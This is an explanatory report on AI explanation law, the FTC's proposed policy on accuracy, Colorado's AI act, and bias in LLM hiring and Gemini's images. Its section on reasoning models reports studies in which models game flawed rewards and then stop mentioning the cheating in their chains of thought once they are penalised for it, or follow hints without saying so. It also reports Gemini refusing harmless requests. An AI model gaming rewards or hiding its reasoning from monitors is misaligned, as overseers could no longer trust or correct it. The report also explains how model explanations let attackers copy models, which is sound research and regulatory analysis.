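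CK challenged that refusal in Vienna's administrative court, which found clear signs that the agency's account was false. The agency had sent CK a score showing very good credit standing, but the assessment behind the refusal had apparently found the opposite. A court-appointed expert said CK needed the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different facts received the same value. To let her check these, the expert also wanted the agency to disclose scores it had calculated with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

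The Vienna court asked the CJEU how much of this the GDPR required. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 27, 2025), the CJEU recognised a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and must let the person understand which of their data the company used and how. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step meets that standard, but a company can't refuse to explain a system because it is complicated.

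The judgment suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. For example, the agency could tell her that she would have passed if she had lived at the same address for two more years. If the Vienna court confirms that the actual assessment differed from the score the agency sent her, the agency must also explain why.

The CJEU ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or someone else's personal data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court. That body weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. It might order full disclosure, partial disclosure or another form of explanation, but the person should still receive some information. The CJEU also ruled out an Austrian law that generally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret,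 because the interests must be weighed case by case.

This is a stronger check than the American state laws on frontier models provide, since those let developers redact trade secrets from their safety frameworks without showing the redacted passages to any official. The European procedure also makes companies less likely to claim secrecy for something trivial, because an official will read what they withhold. But it is slow, and few people would pursue a €10 phone contract for as long as CK did. The CJEU ruled more than five years after the 2019 judgment in her favour, and the Vienna court still had to decide what she would receive.

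The European consumer organisation BEUC wants the same standard for Article 86. Its *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that an explanation should also help people recognise breaches of the AI Act, such as biased data or missing human oversight, so that they can complain to a regulator. That would make the right more useful, but it goes beyond the article's text, which covers only the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A lender can explain both accurately without mentioning how it tested its training data. BEUC has asked for official guidelines, including a requirement to give reasons for refusing an explanation.

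### How an explanation can leak the model

Suppose a lender calculates each applicant's score as s = w·x + b. The list x contains 20 facts about the applicant, such as income and debts, w contains a weight for each fact, and b is a constant. A competitor who wants to copy the model has to find 21 numbers, the 20 weights and b.

If the lender shows only exact scores, the competitor needs 21 well-chosen applications. In the simplest case, one application sets every input to zero, and its score is b. Each of the other 20 sets a different input to one and the rest to zero, so subtracting b from its score gives that input's weight. A real lender would reject such odd applications, but 21 realistic ones also work if they differ in the right ways.

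The lender might also provide a gradient, which shows how fast the score changes as each input changes. For this model the gradient is w, so one application reveals all 20 weights. The competitor can then calculate b by subtracting w·x from the score for that application, and so needs only one query instead of 21.

*Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (Milli, Schmidt and colleagues, 2018) extends this observation about linear models to attacks on neural networks with one hidden layer. Each unit in that layer switches on for some inputs and off for others. The gradient stays constant until a unit switches, then jumps. An attacker can find a jump by repeatedly halving the distance between two points with different gradients. The attacker can then work out that unit's weights, except for their sign, from the size of the jump, and recover the signs in a later step.

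For a network with d inputs and h hidden units, the method needs roughly h log h queries, regardless of d. An attacker who sees only predictions needs at least on the order of d × h queries. The proof assumes exact gradients and covers only networks whose hidden units have weights independent of one another.

Later experiments show that the problem extends to more complex models, though the number of queries an attacker needs varies enormously. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) reviewed 25 studies of attacks that use explanations. In Milli's experiments on handwritten digits, a copied network reached 95% accuracy after 10 gradient queries, compared with 1,000 queries that returned only labels. Each gradient contains a number for every pixel, so the attacker got far more information per query. Another attack on an image classifier reached about 81% accuracy with 2.5 million gradient queries,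 where a method without explanations needed 20 million. A company would probably still notice 2.5 million queries.

The review also covers counterfactual explanations, which describe a similar case that would have got a different result. This is close to what the CJEU suggested for CK. In one study, an attacker used 1,000 queries for such explanations to build a copy of a model that agreed with the original about 93% of the time on census data. In another, the attacker recovered some decision trees exactly. With the 20-input credit model, 20 applicants could together work out where the lender draws the line between acceptance and refusal if each learned an exact tipping point and their cases differed enough.

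Explanations can reveal private information about people as well as details of the model. Some attacks use a stolen explanation report to reconstruct the private information a person submitted. Others try to determine whether a person's record was in the training data. On a home-loan dataset, one such attack identified about 5% of the records used in training while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. In several other tests, it did little better than guessing.

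Oksuz and colleagues found no defence that worked in every case. In one study, slightly altering the explanations changed the accuracy of a model-copying attack by at most 0.65 percentage points. In another, adding calibrated noise to counterfactual explanations worked better, though noise also makes an explanation less accurate. Switching explanations off doesn't always help, because attackers can sometimes build their own from the model's predictions.

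These results justify withholding exact gradients and limiting how many explanations a person can request, but not refusing to explain a decision to the person it affects. An applicant can usually manage with a rounded figure and the few factors that mattered most, while an attacker needs precise answers to many questions. A company that fears copying can also disclose the full calculation only to the regulator, as the CJEU's procedure allows.

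### When people use an explanation to cheat

Milli and colleagues also noted that people may find it easier to game a model once they know how it works, which makes its predictions less accurate. How serious this is depends on whether a person can change the input without changing what it is supposed to measure. If a lender says that an applicant has too much debt and the applicant pays some off, both benefit. But in the 2000s, American companies sold customers a place as an authorised user on a stranger's well-managed credit card. The customer's score went up although their habits hadn't changed.

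A lender can reduce this problem by choosing inputs that are hard to fake and checking them against other records. It must still give rejected applicants a reason, and a clear reason often shows them how to become better borrowers.

Fraud detection is a harder case because explaining each blocked payment in detail would let a thief test the system until a payment got through. For example, a thief who learns that a bank blocks card payments above €400 from a new device will try €390. The AI Act partly addresses this by excluding systems that detect financial fraud from its high-risk category for credit scoring, so Article 86 usually won't apply to them.

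The GDPR may still apply if an automated fraud check has a serious effect, such as closing someone's only bank account. However, it lets EU countries restrict the right to an explanation by law where this is necessary and proportionate to protect other people's rights. A bank could tell the customer that it considered a payment unusual, offer a review by an employee, and show the detection rules only to the regulator. This would let honest customers get mistakes corrected without revealing much to thieves.

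### Why companies hide a model's reasoning

A reasoning model seems to offer an easier way to explain decisions, because it writes out its reasoning before it answers. OpenAI released the first widely used one, o1-preview, in September 2024, but hid the raw chain of thought and showed users a model-written summary instead. In *Learning to Reason with LLMs*, OpenAI said it had weighed user experience, competitive advantage and the possibility of monitoring the reasoning, and acknowledged that its decision had disadvantages.

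The worry about competitors was well founded. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model that showed its reasoning in full. DeepSeek also made smaller models much better at mathematics by training them on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning written with R1's help. A full chain of thought is useful to someone copying a model for much the same reason a gradient is, because each query reveals more than the answer alone.

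Raw reasoning can also contain material that the final answer leaves out. A model might work through the steps of making a poison before deciding to refuse. OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in 2025, so anyone running them could read the whole chain of thought. But OpenAI advised developers not to show it directly to their users because it might contain harmful or invented content.

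Hiding the reasoning from users may also make it more useful for monitoring. If users could read it, a company would be under pressure to make it polite and reassuring. Training the model to write that way could teach it to leave suspicious plans out of the text while still carrying them out. In a 2025 OpenAI study, Baker and colleagues trained a model on coding tasks where it could cheat, and used a second model to watch for cheating. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the chain of thought, and 60% when it saw only the model's actions. When the researchers penalised the model for writing about cheating, it went on cheating but stopped mentioning it.

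This is a good reason not to train the text to look acceptable. It is a weaker reason to hide the text, since a company could in principle publish unpolished reasoning with a warning. It is no reason to withhold the reasoning from outside evaluators, who would use it for the same monitoring.

By mid-2025 the main American laboratories had settled on similar policies:

- OpenAI showed summaries of its closed models' reasoning.
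- Google replaced the raw reasoning it had been showing developers for Gemini 2.5 with summaries, and some developers complained that they could no longer find errors in their prompts.
- Anthropic showed the raw reasoning of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, except for passages it encrypted for safety reasons. With its Claude 4 models it began summarising long reasoning, and it offered the full text to some customers by arrangement.

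OpenAI still treated raw reasoning as sensitive in 2026, when it limited how much of its agents' chains of thought METR could quote in a report on the Hugging Face breach.

### Whether the reasoning reflects what drove the answer

Even the full chain of thought can be misleading. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues nudged models towards a particular answer, either by having the user suggest it or by making A the correct option in every example question. When the nudge pointed to a wrong answer, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points on a set of reasoning tasks. The models' written explanations often supported the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the nudge.

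These older models hadn't been trained specifically to reason. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested newer reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked each multiple-choice question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. If the model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably influenced it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in only 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

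The same study trained models on tasks with a flaw that let them earn a reward for wrong answers. The models learned to exploit the flaw almost every time, but in most test settings they mentioned doing so in less than 2% of cases. The chain of thought often contained an invented justification for the wrong answer instead.

A model's written reasoning is more informative when the model needs it to do the task. Emmons and colleagues at Google DeepMind found in 2025 that models struggled to hide a forbidden goal from a monitor when pursuing it required several difficult steps. Similarly, after the Hugging Face breach, METR found useful evidence about a long attack in the agents' chains of thought. Following a hint on a multiple-choice question doesn't require difficult steps, so a model can do it without writing anything about the hint.

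Many decisions about people are more like the multiple-choice questions. An applicant's name or postcode might make a model more likely to refuse a loan, and the model could then write a sensible paragraph about debt. A bank that read only that paragraph would miss the discrimination. These experiments can't show how often this happens in lending, because they used test questions and models that have since been replaced. But they show that a convincing chain of thought isn't enough to rule out discrimination.

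### What the law could require

None of the laws discussed in this section expressly requires a company to publish a chain of thought. American credit law requires lenders to give reasons for their decisions, and the European rights entitle people to an explanation. The frontier-model rules don't give the public access to the chain of thought either. The EU's Code of Practice requires developers to tell the AI Office if a chain of thought becomes harder for people to read, but not to show the text to users.

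Regulators have more power to ask for hidden reasoning. In the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up version of the AI Act (2026), the provisions on the Commission's access to information and models don't mention chains of thought but are probably broad enough to cover them. Data protection authorities can demand whatever information their work requires from the company that controls personal data and from a supplier that processes it for the company.

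An affected person might also have a claim to the reasoning itself. If a lender stores a model's reasoning about an applicant, that text probably contains the applicant's personal data, and the GDPR gives people access to their data as well as to an explanation. The lender could object that the reasoning includes trade secrets, and an authority or court would again have to weigh the applicant's right of access against the lender's interest in secrecy. But the lender may never have had the raw text, because the laboratory that runs the model may have returned only a summary.

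The lender still has to explain its decision. The CJEU held that complexity does not excuse a failure to explain, and a supplier's secrecy is unlikely to excuse it either, since the lender chose the supplier. A company that uses a hidden-reasoning model to refuse loans therefore needs another way to find out the reasons for each refusal.

A summary could satisfy the duty in form, and the CJEU's standard may even favour one, since thousands of words of raw reasoning would hardly be concise. Accuracy is harder to achieve, because the explanation must describe what the company "actually applied". A summary of a chain of thought can be wrong because the summariser left something out, or because the real cause never appeared in the chain of thought. The credit agency had already given CK an account that apparently contradicted the assessment used to refuse her. American notices must describe the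 factors the lender really considered, so they have the same weakness if the lender copies its reasons from a model's summary.

A lender can get better evidence by rerunning the application with a higher income, then with a different postcode, to see which change reverses the decision. It would need to repeat each test several times, since a language model can give different answers to the same question. The applicant would get the kind of explanation the CJEU suggested, and the laboratory wouldn't have to reveal its model's reasoning. If the answer kept changing for an identical application, the lender would have no honest reason to put in the letter, and it shouldn't be using the model to decide who gets a loan.

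## Anti-discrimination law and truthful outputs: Colorado and the Federal Trade Commission

A lender that finds that its model treats some groups unfairly will probably want to change the model. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer-protection agency, warned that some such changes could be illegal unless the developer tells users about them. Its main example was a Colorado law on discrimination by automated systems, which it said pressures developers to distort accurate outputs. Critics replied that fairer systems are often more accurate, and that Colorado's law doesn't require anyone to deceive.

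### Colorado's first law and its replacement

Colorado passed SB 24-205 in 2024. It covered AI systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", such as whether someone got a job or a loan. Developers and deployers (the companies that use the systems) had a duty to avoid "algorithmic discrimination". The act defined this to include unlawful disparate impact as well as unlawful differences in treatment, so a company could break the law without meaning to discriminate.

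The act never took effect. It was due to start in February 2026, but industry objected, and legislators who met in August 2025 to amend it could agree only to delay it until June 30, 2026 (Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026)). A working group of companies, consumer advocates, hospitals and school districts then negotiated a replacement.

In December 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which said that Colorado's AI law might "force AI models to produce false results". The order created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws. It also gave the FTC 90 days to explain when the federal ban on deception overrides state laws that "require alterations to the truthful outputs of AI models".

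Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado's Attorney General on April 9, 2026, arguing that the act was unconstitutional. The Justice Department joined the case on April 24, arguing that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by compelling developers to discriminate. The act's text gave this argument some support, because its definition of discrimination excluded efforts to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination. On April 27 the court barred the Attorney General from enforcing the act. According to Arnold & Porter, the court did not rule on the merits and halted enforcement because the legislature was likely to replace the act.

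The legislature did so in May with SB 26-189, which takes effect on January 1, 2027.

| | SB 24-205 (repealed) | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Technology covered | AI that makes a consequential decision or is a substantial factor in it | Any technology that processes personal data and materially influences such a decision |
| Discrimination | A new duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination | Existing anti-discrimination laws apply |
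| Deployer's duties before use | Risk policy, impact assessment and notice to consumers | Notice to consumers |
| After an unfavourable decision | Explanation, correction of data and an appeal | Access to data, correction and human review |

Under the new act, developers can still be liable if their tool discriminates when a customer uses it as intended. The developer and customer then share liability according to their relative fault. Developers aren't liable for uses they didn't intend. Only the Attorney General can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Companies normally get 60 days to fix a problem first.

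Colorado has replaced the law that xAI challenged, but Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported that the lawsuit was continuing and that enforcement was still suspended. According to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026), the April order also covers any legislation that amends the original act, and lasts until the state finishes its rules and the court rules on xAI's challenge. The new act may therefore take effect before anyone can enforce it.

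### The FTC's argument

The FTC published its proposed policy statement on July 1, almost four months after the president's deadline. The commissioners approved it 2-0 and invited comments until July 31. The FTC doesn't appear to have issued a final version by early December. Even a final statement would only describe how the agency intends to apply existing law.

That law is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, meaning something that could affect the consumer's choices. The FTC applies this to AI in four steps:

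1. Users expect accuracy. AI companies present their products, explicitly and implicitly, as tools that try to give the best possible answer, and consumers rely on this.
2. Undisclosed steering misleads them. If a company deliberately designs its system to pursue some other goal and doesn't say so, users get a different product from the one they think they are using.
3. State law is no defence. The deception is the same whether the company's motive is profit, politics or compliance with a state law.
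4. Conflicting state law gives way. A state law that requires a company to deceive its customers conflicts with Section 5, so federal law preempts (overrides) it.

The FTC doesn't object to hallucinations, the false statements that models produce because of technical limits, unless a company misrepresents how often they happen. It objects to deliberate distortion, and gives the example of a company that secretly trains a model to alter its answers to factual questions in order to correct what the developer considers "historical injustices" in the facts.

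The FTC's evidence of what users expect comes largely from marketing. PPC Land reports that the FTC cited Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure", xAI's description of its Grok chatbot as a "truth-seeking AI companion", and a figure that more than 90% of users don't check AI outputs further. Sayyed (2026), in comments for the think tank TechFreedom, called much of this language puffery, the legal term for boasts that ordinary consumers don't take seriously. Sayyed also objected that the FTC had derived one promise for the whole industry from different companies' slogans.

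The puffery objection is strong against the slogan "Meet your thinking partner" but weaker against the word "accurate". A group of State Attorneys General (2026) opposed the proposal on other grounds but agreed that consumers value accurate outputs and rely on what companies say about their models.

Steering is harder to define. Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026) pointed out that there is no "unaltered" model to compare a steered one with. A language model that has only learned to predict text will continue a question with more questions. Developers have to train it to answer, and in doing so they choose which answers to reward. The FTC can reply that it doesn't need a neutral model because it asks only whether the developer's goal matches what users expect. But PPC Land noted that the proposal doesn't define where ordinary safety training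 ends and "ideological steering" begins.

The proposal is easier to defend if read narrowly. Moriarty (2026), in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction*, pointed out that the legal analysis concerns companies' claims about their models, not the models' outputs. On this reading, a company may build a chatbot with any political slant, as long as it doesn't claim or imply otherwise.

### How disclosure could cure the deception

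Suppose a company sells a tool that ranks job applicants by predicted job performance. It finds that using data on employment gaps makes the predictions slightly more accurate but counts heavily against women who took time off to have children. The company removes that data but still advertises "the most accurate ranking possible". Under the FTC's theory, it could be deceiving the employers who buy the tool.

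The deception arises because the tool doesn't do what the employer expects, so the company could prevent it by changing that expectation. It could show a notice above every ranking: "This tool ignores gaps in employment, which may make its predictions slightly less accurate." The employer could then buy the tool for that reason or choose another. The FTC accepts this in principle. According to its summary, reposted by Compliance Alliance's *Proposed Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), a company "may be able to avert potential deception" by making truthful statements about its model's aims.

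A sentence in the terms of service isn't enough notice, and neither is a single notice that later advertising contradicts. The further a system departs from what users would otherwise expect, the more prominent and persistent the notice must be. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026) raises the question of whether a company could simply say that a system's outputs are designed to comply with anti-discrimination law. The FTC hasn't answered, and it could reasonably say that the employer can't learn what changed from such a general sentence.

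It is also unclear who has to give the notice when one company trains a model, another adapts it for hiring and a third uses it. Colorado's new act could help, because it already requires developers to give deployers a description of a tool's limitations and intended uses. The developer could explain the adjustment in that description. Applicants may need to know too, since the FTC has treated workers as consumers in other cases.

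### When equal treatment and accuracy conflict

The FTC is right that fairness and accuracy can conflict. For example, suppose a test predicts who will default on a loan in two groups of 1,000 people. In Group A, 500 people will default, and in Group B, 200 will. The test flags 80% of the future defaulters in each group, and 80% of the people it flags in each group will default.

| | Group A | Group B |
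|---|---|---|
| Will default | 500 | 200 |
| Will repay | 500 | 800 |
| Correctly flagged | 400 | 160 |
| Wrongly flagged | 100 | 40 |
| Share of reliable borrowers wrongly flagged | 20% | 5% |

Flagged borrowers are equally likely to default in both groups, and the test flags the same share of defaulters in each. But a reliable borrower in Group A is four times as likely to be flagged as one in the other group.

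The statistician Alexandra Chouldechova showed in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact* (2017) that this follows from a general formula:

FPR = p/(1−p) × (1−PPV)/PPV × TPR

- FPR, the false-positive rate, is the share of people without the outcome whom the test wrongly flags.
- p, the base rate, is the share of the group that has the outcome.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who have the outcome.
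- TPR, the true-positive rate, is the share of people with the outcome whom the test flags.

The formula comes from counting flags. In a group of N people, the test correctly flags TPR × p × N. For each correct flag there are (1−PPV)/PPV wrong ones, which here means one wrong flag for every four correct ones. Multiplying this ratio by the number of correct flags gives the number of wrong flags, and dividing that by the (1−p) × N people without the outcome gives the false-positive rate.

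For Group A, p/(1−p) is 0.5/0.5, or 1, so the formula gives a false-positive rate of 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 20%. For Group B, p/(1−p) is 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, which gives 5%. If two groups have different base rates but the same PPV and TPR, their false-positive rates must differ. The only exceptions are a test that never flags anyone wrongly and one that never flags anyone correctly. Better engineering can shrink the difference by reducing errors, but can't remove it while the test still flags some people wrongly.

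A lender that requires equal false-positive rates must give up something else. It could lower Group A's rate to 5% and keep 80% of its flags there correct, but it would then find only 100 of the group's 500 defaulters. Or it could raise Group B's rate to 20% and still find 160 defaulters, but it would also wrongly flag 160 people, so only half of its flags in that group would be correct.

This conflict became famous in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a tool that American courts used to predict reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated about 45% of Black defendants and about 23% of white defendants as higher risk. The tool's maker replied that a given score was about equally reliable for both groups. Both claims could be true because the two groups had different recorded reoffending rates.

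Disparate-impact law usually starts by comparing the share of each group that gets the job or the loan. Under long-standing federal guidelines, if one group's hiring rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, that is generally evidence of disparate impact. But the employer can defend a test by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business, unless a less discriminatory alternative would work as well. The law therefore doesn't require equal results no matter how much they reduce accuracy, although a cautious developer might aim for them to avoid being sued.

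### Why the formula doesn't settle the dispute

The formula relies on recorded outcomes, which may be wrong. COMPAS was judged by new arrests, but police don't detect every crime or watch every neighbourhood equally. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues studied a tool that American hospitals used to find patients who needed extra care. It used predicted medical costs as a substitute for medical need. The tool predicted spending accurately, but less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, so it underestimated how ill Black patients were. The researchers calculated that correcting this would raise the Black share of patients selected for extra help from about 18% to 47%.

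Debiasing can also improve accuracy directly. In its comments to the FTC, the ACLU (2026), a civil liberties organisation, described a LinkedIn algorithm that promoted men over women because men looked for jobs more aggressively, not because they were better qualified. Removing that effect should help employers find better candidates. Beaudet, writing for The Digital Chamber, an industry group, gave the example of face recognition, which needs extra training to work equally well on Black and white faces. This training makes the product more accurate for people it previously served badly. These examples show that debiasing does not always reduce accuracy, but they do not refute the FTC's claim that it sometimes can.

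A lender can also change its rule for approving loans without making its predictions false. It can honestly estimate that an applicant has a 30% chance of default and still decide to lend, perhaps a smaller amount. The FTC's concern makes more sense if a developer secretly changes the 30% to 20% and still calls it the best available estimate.

American employers have less room to separate the two, because the Civil Rights Act of 1991 bars them from adjusting test scores or setting different passing scores by race or sex. They can usually respond to disparate impact only by looking for a better test or dropping inputs that do more harm than good. The crudest kind of steering, adding points for group membership, is therefore already illegal in hiring, whether or not the FTC's theory is correct.

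### What happened when language models screened job applicants

Language models can discriminate even when applicants' qualifications are identical. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks gave models résumés that differed only in signs of race or sex, such as names, and asked whether to interview each applicant. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open-weight models.

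Karvonen and Marks found that models instructed not to discriminate could still show bias when hiring prompts included details that a real employer might add, such as the company's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, and an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Earlier tests, which used short, artificial prompts, had suggested that such instructions were enough to prevent bias. With the added details, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. Wherever the models showed a significant bias, it favoured Black applicants over white ones and women over men. Clues such as the college an applicant had attended could produce the same effect without a name, and the models' chains of thought gave no sign of the bias.

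The researchers then used a simple artificial dataset to find the pattern in each open-weight model's internal calculations that corresponded to race or sex, and set it to the same neutral value for every applicant. This reduced the differences to below 2.5 percentage points in every test, and usually below one, with little effect on the models' general performance. Employers that use closed models can't do this themselves.

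These results complicate the FTC's view. The correction deliberately changes outputs to make them fairer, but an employer who asked for the best candidates would probably say it made the tool more accurate. Anti-discrimination law also protects white and male applicants, so Colorado's law could push a developer to remove the kind of bias the administration itself complains about.

Other studies support part of the finding. David Rozado (2025) gave 22 language models pairs of similarly qualified candidates with male and female names, and they chose the woman about 57% of the time. In *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues used an automated search to find influences that six models didn't mention in their reasoning about hiring, loans and university admissions. They again detected effects of race and gender, though this is a partial replication because their method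 was different.

The direction of the bias is less certain. Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024) tested models that match résumés to job descriptions by text similarity. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85% of tests and names associated with women in only 11%. Such models work differently from chatbots, so the studies don't contradict each other, but an employer can't assume its own tool leans either way. Developers have also replaced most of the models in these studies. The sensible response is to test each tool with the employer's real prompts, and again when the model changes.

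### The ACLU's and EPIC's objections

The ACLU argued that the FTC would be policing speech it should leave alone while objecting to legitimate state rules on conduct. In the ACLU's view, the First Amendment protects a developer's choices about what a chatbot says, such as its tone or its refusal to produce violent content, much as it protects a newspaper's editorial decisions. The ACLU regards using a model to decide who gets a job or a home as conduct, which governments have long regulated.

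The FTC's best reply is that it would be regulating what companies say to sell their products, and the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading commercial claims. This argument is strong if a company promises political neutrality but secretly trains its model to favour one party. It is weaker if a slogan only implies the promise, because the agency then has to decide what an unbiased answer to a contested question would be. The ACLU also warned that forcing companies to describe their editorial choices could be compelled speech.

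The ACLU said the FTC had no evidence that people expect AI systems to ignore anti-discrimination law, and cited a survey in which 91% of British adults believed that AI should treat people fairly. Consumers may reasonably expect a hiring tool to be lawful. The FTC accepts that users don't expect AI systems to produce content that the First Amendment clearly doesn't protect.

That survey shows what people want, not what they think a particular product does. An employer may expect a tool to obey the law and still be surprised that the developer reduced its accuracy to comply, especially if the law didn't require the change. The ACLU's argument is stronger when the adjustment removes an unlawful or irrelevant influence, but the FTC's is stronger when a developer goes well beyond its legal duties without disclosing it.

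The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, argued in its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2026) that Congress has repeatedly refused to block state AI laws and that the FTC can't block them through a policy statement instead. It accused the agency of threatening companies with lawsuits and thereby discouraging them from obeying valid laws. It also argued that complying with state AI laws can't violate Section 5, and that companies that ignore those laws are more likely to be deceiving consumers.

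EPIC is right that a policy statement can't override a state law. But the FTC could answer that Section 5 is a federal statute, which can displace a conflicting state law without saying so. EPIC's claim that compliance is never deceptive goes too far. A company could deceive customers by secretly changing its product to comply with a state law while telling them that nothing had changed. But the deception would come from the company's silence or false statement, neither of which Colorado's law requires.

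### Whether federal law overrides Colorado's

That distinction is also the main weakness in the FTC's preemption argument. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC's AI preemption authority is limited* explains that Section 5 neither expressly overrides state laws nor takes over the whole field of consumer protection, so preemption would require a direct conflict. The clearest conflict arises when a company can't obey both laws, but a developer that adjusts its model because of Colorado's law can satisfy Section 5 by telling users about the adjustment. The International Center for Law & Economics, a research centre that often opposes heavy regulation, also concluded that state AI laws generally don't make it impossible to comply with the FTC Act.

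Courts sometimes find a conflict when a state law is an obstacle to the purposes of a federal one, even if a company could obey both. Arnold & Porter suggests that the FTC could argue on this basis that Colorado's liability rules make secret distortion more likely, because they push developers to make changes that are hard to explain fully to users. That concern is reasonable for a large language model, where one round of training can affect millions of different answers, but less persuasive for a credit score or a hiring tool, where the developer can describe the change in a sentence or two.

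Moriarty notes that Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, called obstacle preemption "an incoherent doctrine" when he was Virginia's solicitor general. The proposal states only that state law is preempted "to the extent it conflicts" with federal regulation. It doesn't identify any provision of Colorado's new act that a developer could obey only by deceiving someone, and most of the act requires companies to tell people more.

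No court has ruled on the FTC's theory. Meanwhile, Colorado's Department of Law published a revised draft of its rules on October 6, which kept the January start date, and held a hearing on October 26. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) asked on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The department offered only a statement that the Attorney General would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapted. Crenshaw pointed out that this statement would not bind later enforcement decisions.

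## Diversity and accuracy in generated content: Gemini's images and federal purchasing rules

In February 2024 Google's Gemini chatbot drew Black Nazi soldiers because Google had tuned it to show a range of people. This became the best-known case of a fairness correction that made a model's output false. In July 2025 President Trump issued an order against "woke AI" that described the episode without naming Google and required federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and politically neutral. Agencies spent much of 2026 turning that requirement into contract terms, while critics asked whether any government can judge neutrality fairly.

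### What went wrong with Gemini's pictures

Image generators learn from pictures on the internet and often exaggerate the stereotypes in them, which can make a set of generated pictures misleading even when no single picture is wrong. When Bloomberg tested Stable Diffusion in 2023, only about 3% of its pictures of judges showed women, although about a third of American judges are women.

Google's Raghavan (2024) explained in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* that Gemini has users all over the world, so someone who asks for football players may want to see a range of people. But someone who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get exactly that.

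Raghavan, then a senior vice president at Google, named two faults. First, the tuning meant to make Gemini show a range of people didn't account for requests where it clearly shouldn't. Second, the model became much more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests because it treated them as sensitive. The first fault explains the images of soldiers. The second may explain why Gemini apparently refused to draw white people, a complaint Gizmodo (2024) also reported. Raghavan said Google hadn't meant it to refuse pictures of any group.

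That account doesn't explain how the tuning worked. Margaret Mitchell, a former co-leader of Google's AI ethics team, suggested to the Washington Post that the app might have added ethnic terms to requests without telling users. Changing "a doctor" to "a South Asian doctor" in this way does no harm, but adding an ethnic term to "a German soldier in 1943" produces a historically inaccurate image.

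Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people on February 22, 2024, about three weeks after launch, as complaints grew (Morris, 2024, *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge*). It began restoring the feature that August, starting with paying customers.

### Requests with and without a factual answer

When a user asks for a picture of "a doctor," no particular race or sex is correct, so the developer has to choose what mix of people the model shows. The mix could match the world's population, match the doctors in the user's country, or be an equal split. Each of these is defensible. Leaving the model unadjusted is also a choice, because the mix then depends on the training images.

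Naming a historical group in a request limits what an accurate picture can show, though some groups leave room for variety. Gemini reportedly answered a request for a US senator from the 1800s with pictures that included Black and Native American women. Those pictures were wrong because no woman served in the Senate until 1922. Two Black men did serve in the 1870s, so one picture of a Black senator could be accurate, but a set showing mostly Black senators would mislead. A user may also want an inaccurate picture, such as a Black Viking for a fantasy novel, but Gemini's mistake was to make such changes for people who hadn't asked for them.

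### Testing whether models know when groups differ

Language models make similar mistakes in text. In one example from *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025), a Claude model wrongly said that military fitness requirements are the same for men and women. The Stanford team blamed a common definition of fairness that counts any difference in how a model treats groups as bias. Of 37 earlier fairness tests for language models, 32 rewarded a model for ignoring group differences.

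The team wrote eight new tests of 2,000 multiple-choice questions each. The right answer distinguishes between two groups in half of each test's questions and treats them alike in the rest. Four tests are descriptive, meaning they ask about facts, such as which employers may lawfully consider religion when hiring. For example, a synagogue may restrict its search for an executive director to Reform Jews. The other four are normative, meaning they ask questions that depend on values, such as who should avoid wearing a Native American war bonnet to a costume party.

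Each model got two scores:

- Difference awareness is the share of questions in the first half on which the model picks the right group.
- Contextual awareness shows whether the model distinguishes between groups only when it should. It divides those same correct answers by their total plus the number of times the model wrongly picked a group in the second half.

If a model picks the right group on 600 of the first 1,000 questions and wrongly singles out a group on 200 of the other 1,000, its difference awareness is 0.6 and its contextual awareness is 600/(600+200), or 0.75. A model that guessed would score about a third on both.

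The researchers tested ten models from late 2024. GPT-4o and Google's Gemma-2 9b looked fairest on popular older tests, scoring at least 0.95, but they rarely scored above 0.75 on the new ones. More capable models had better contextual awareness but no better difference awareness, so the problem doesn't seem to disappear as models improve.

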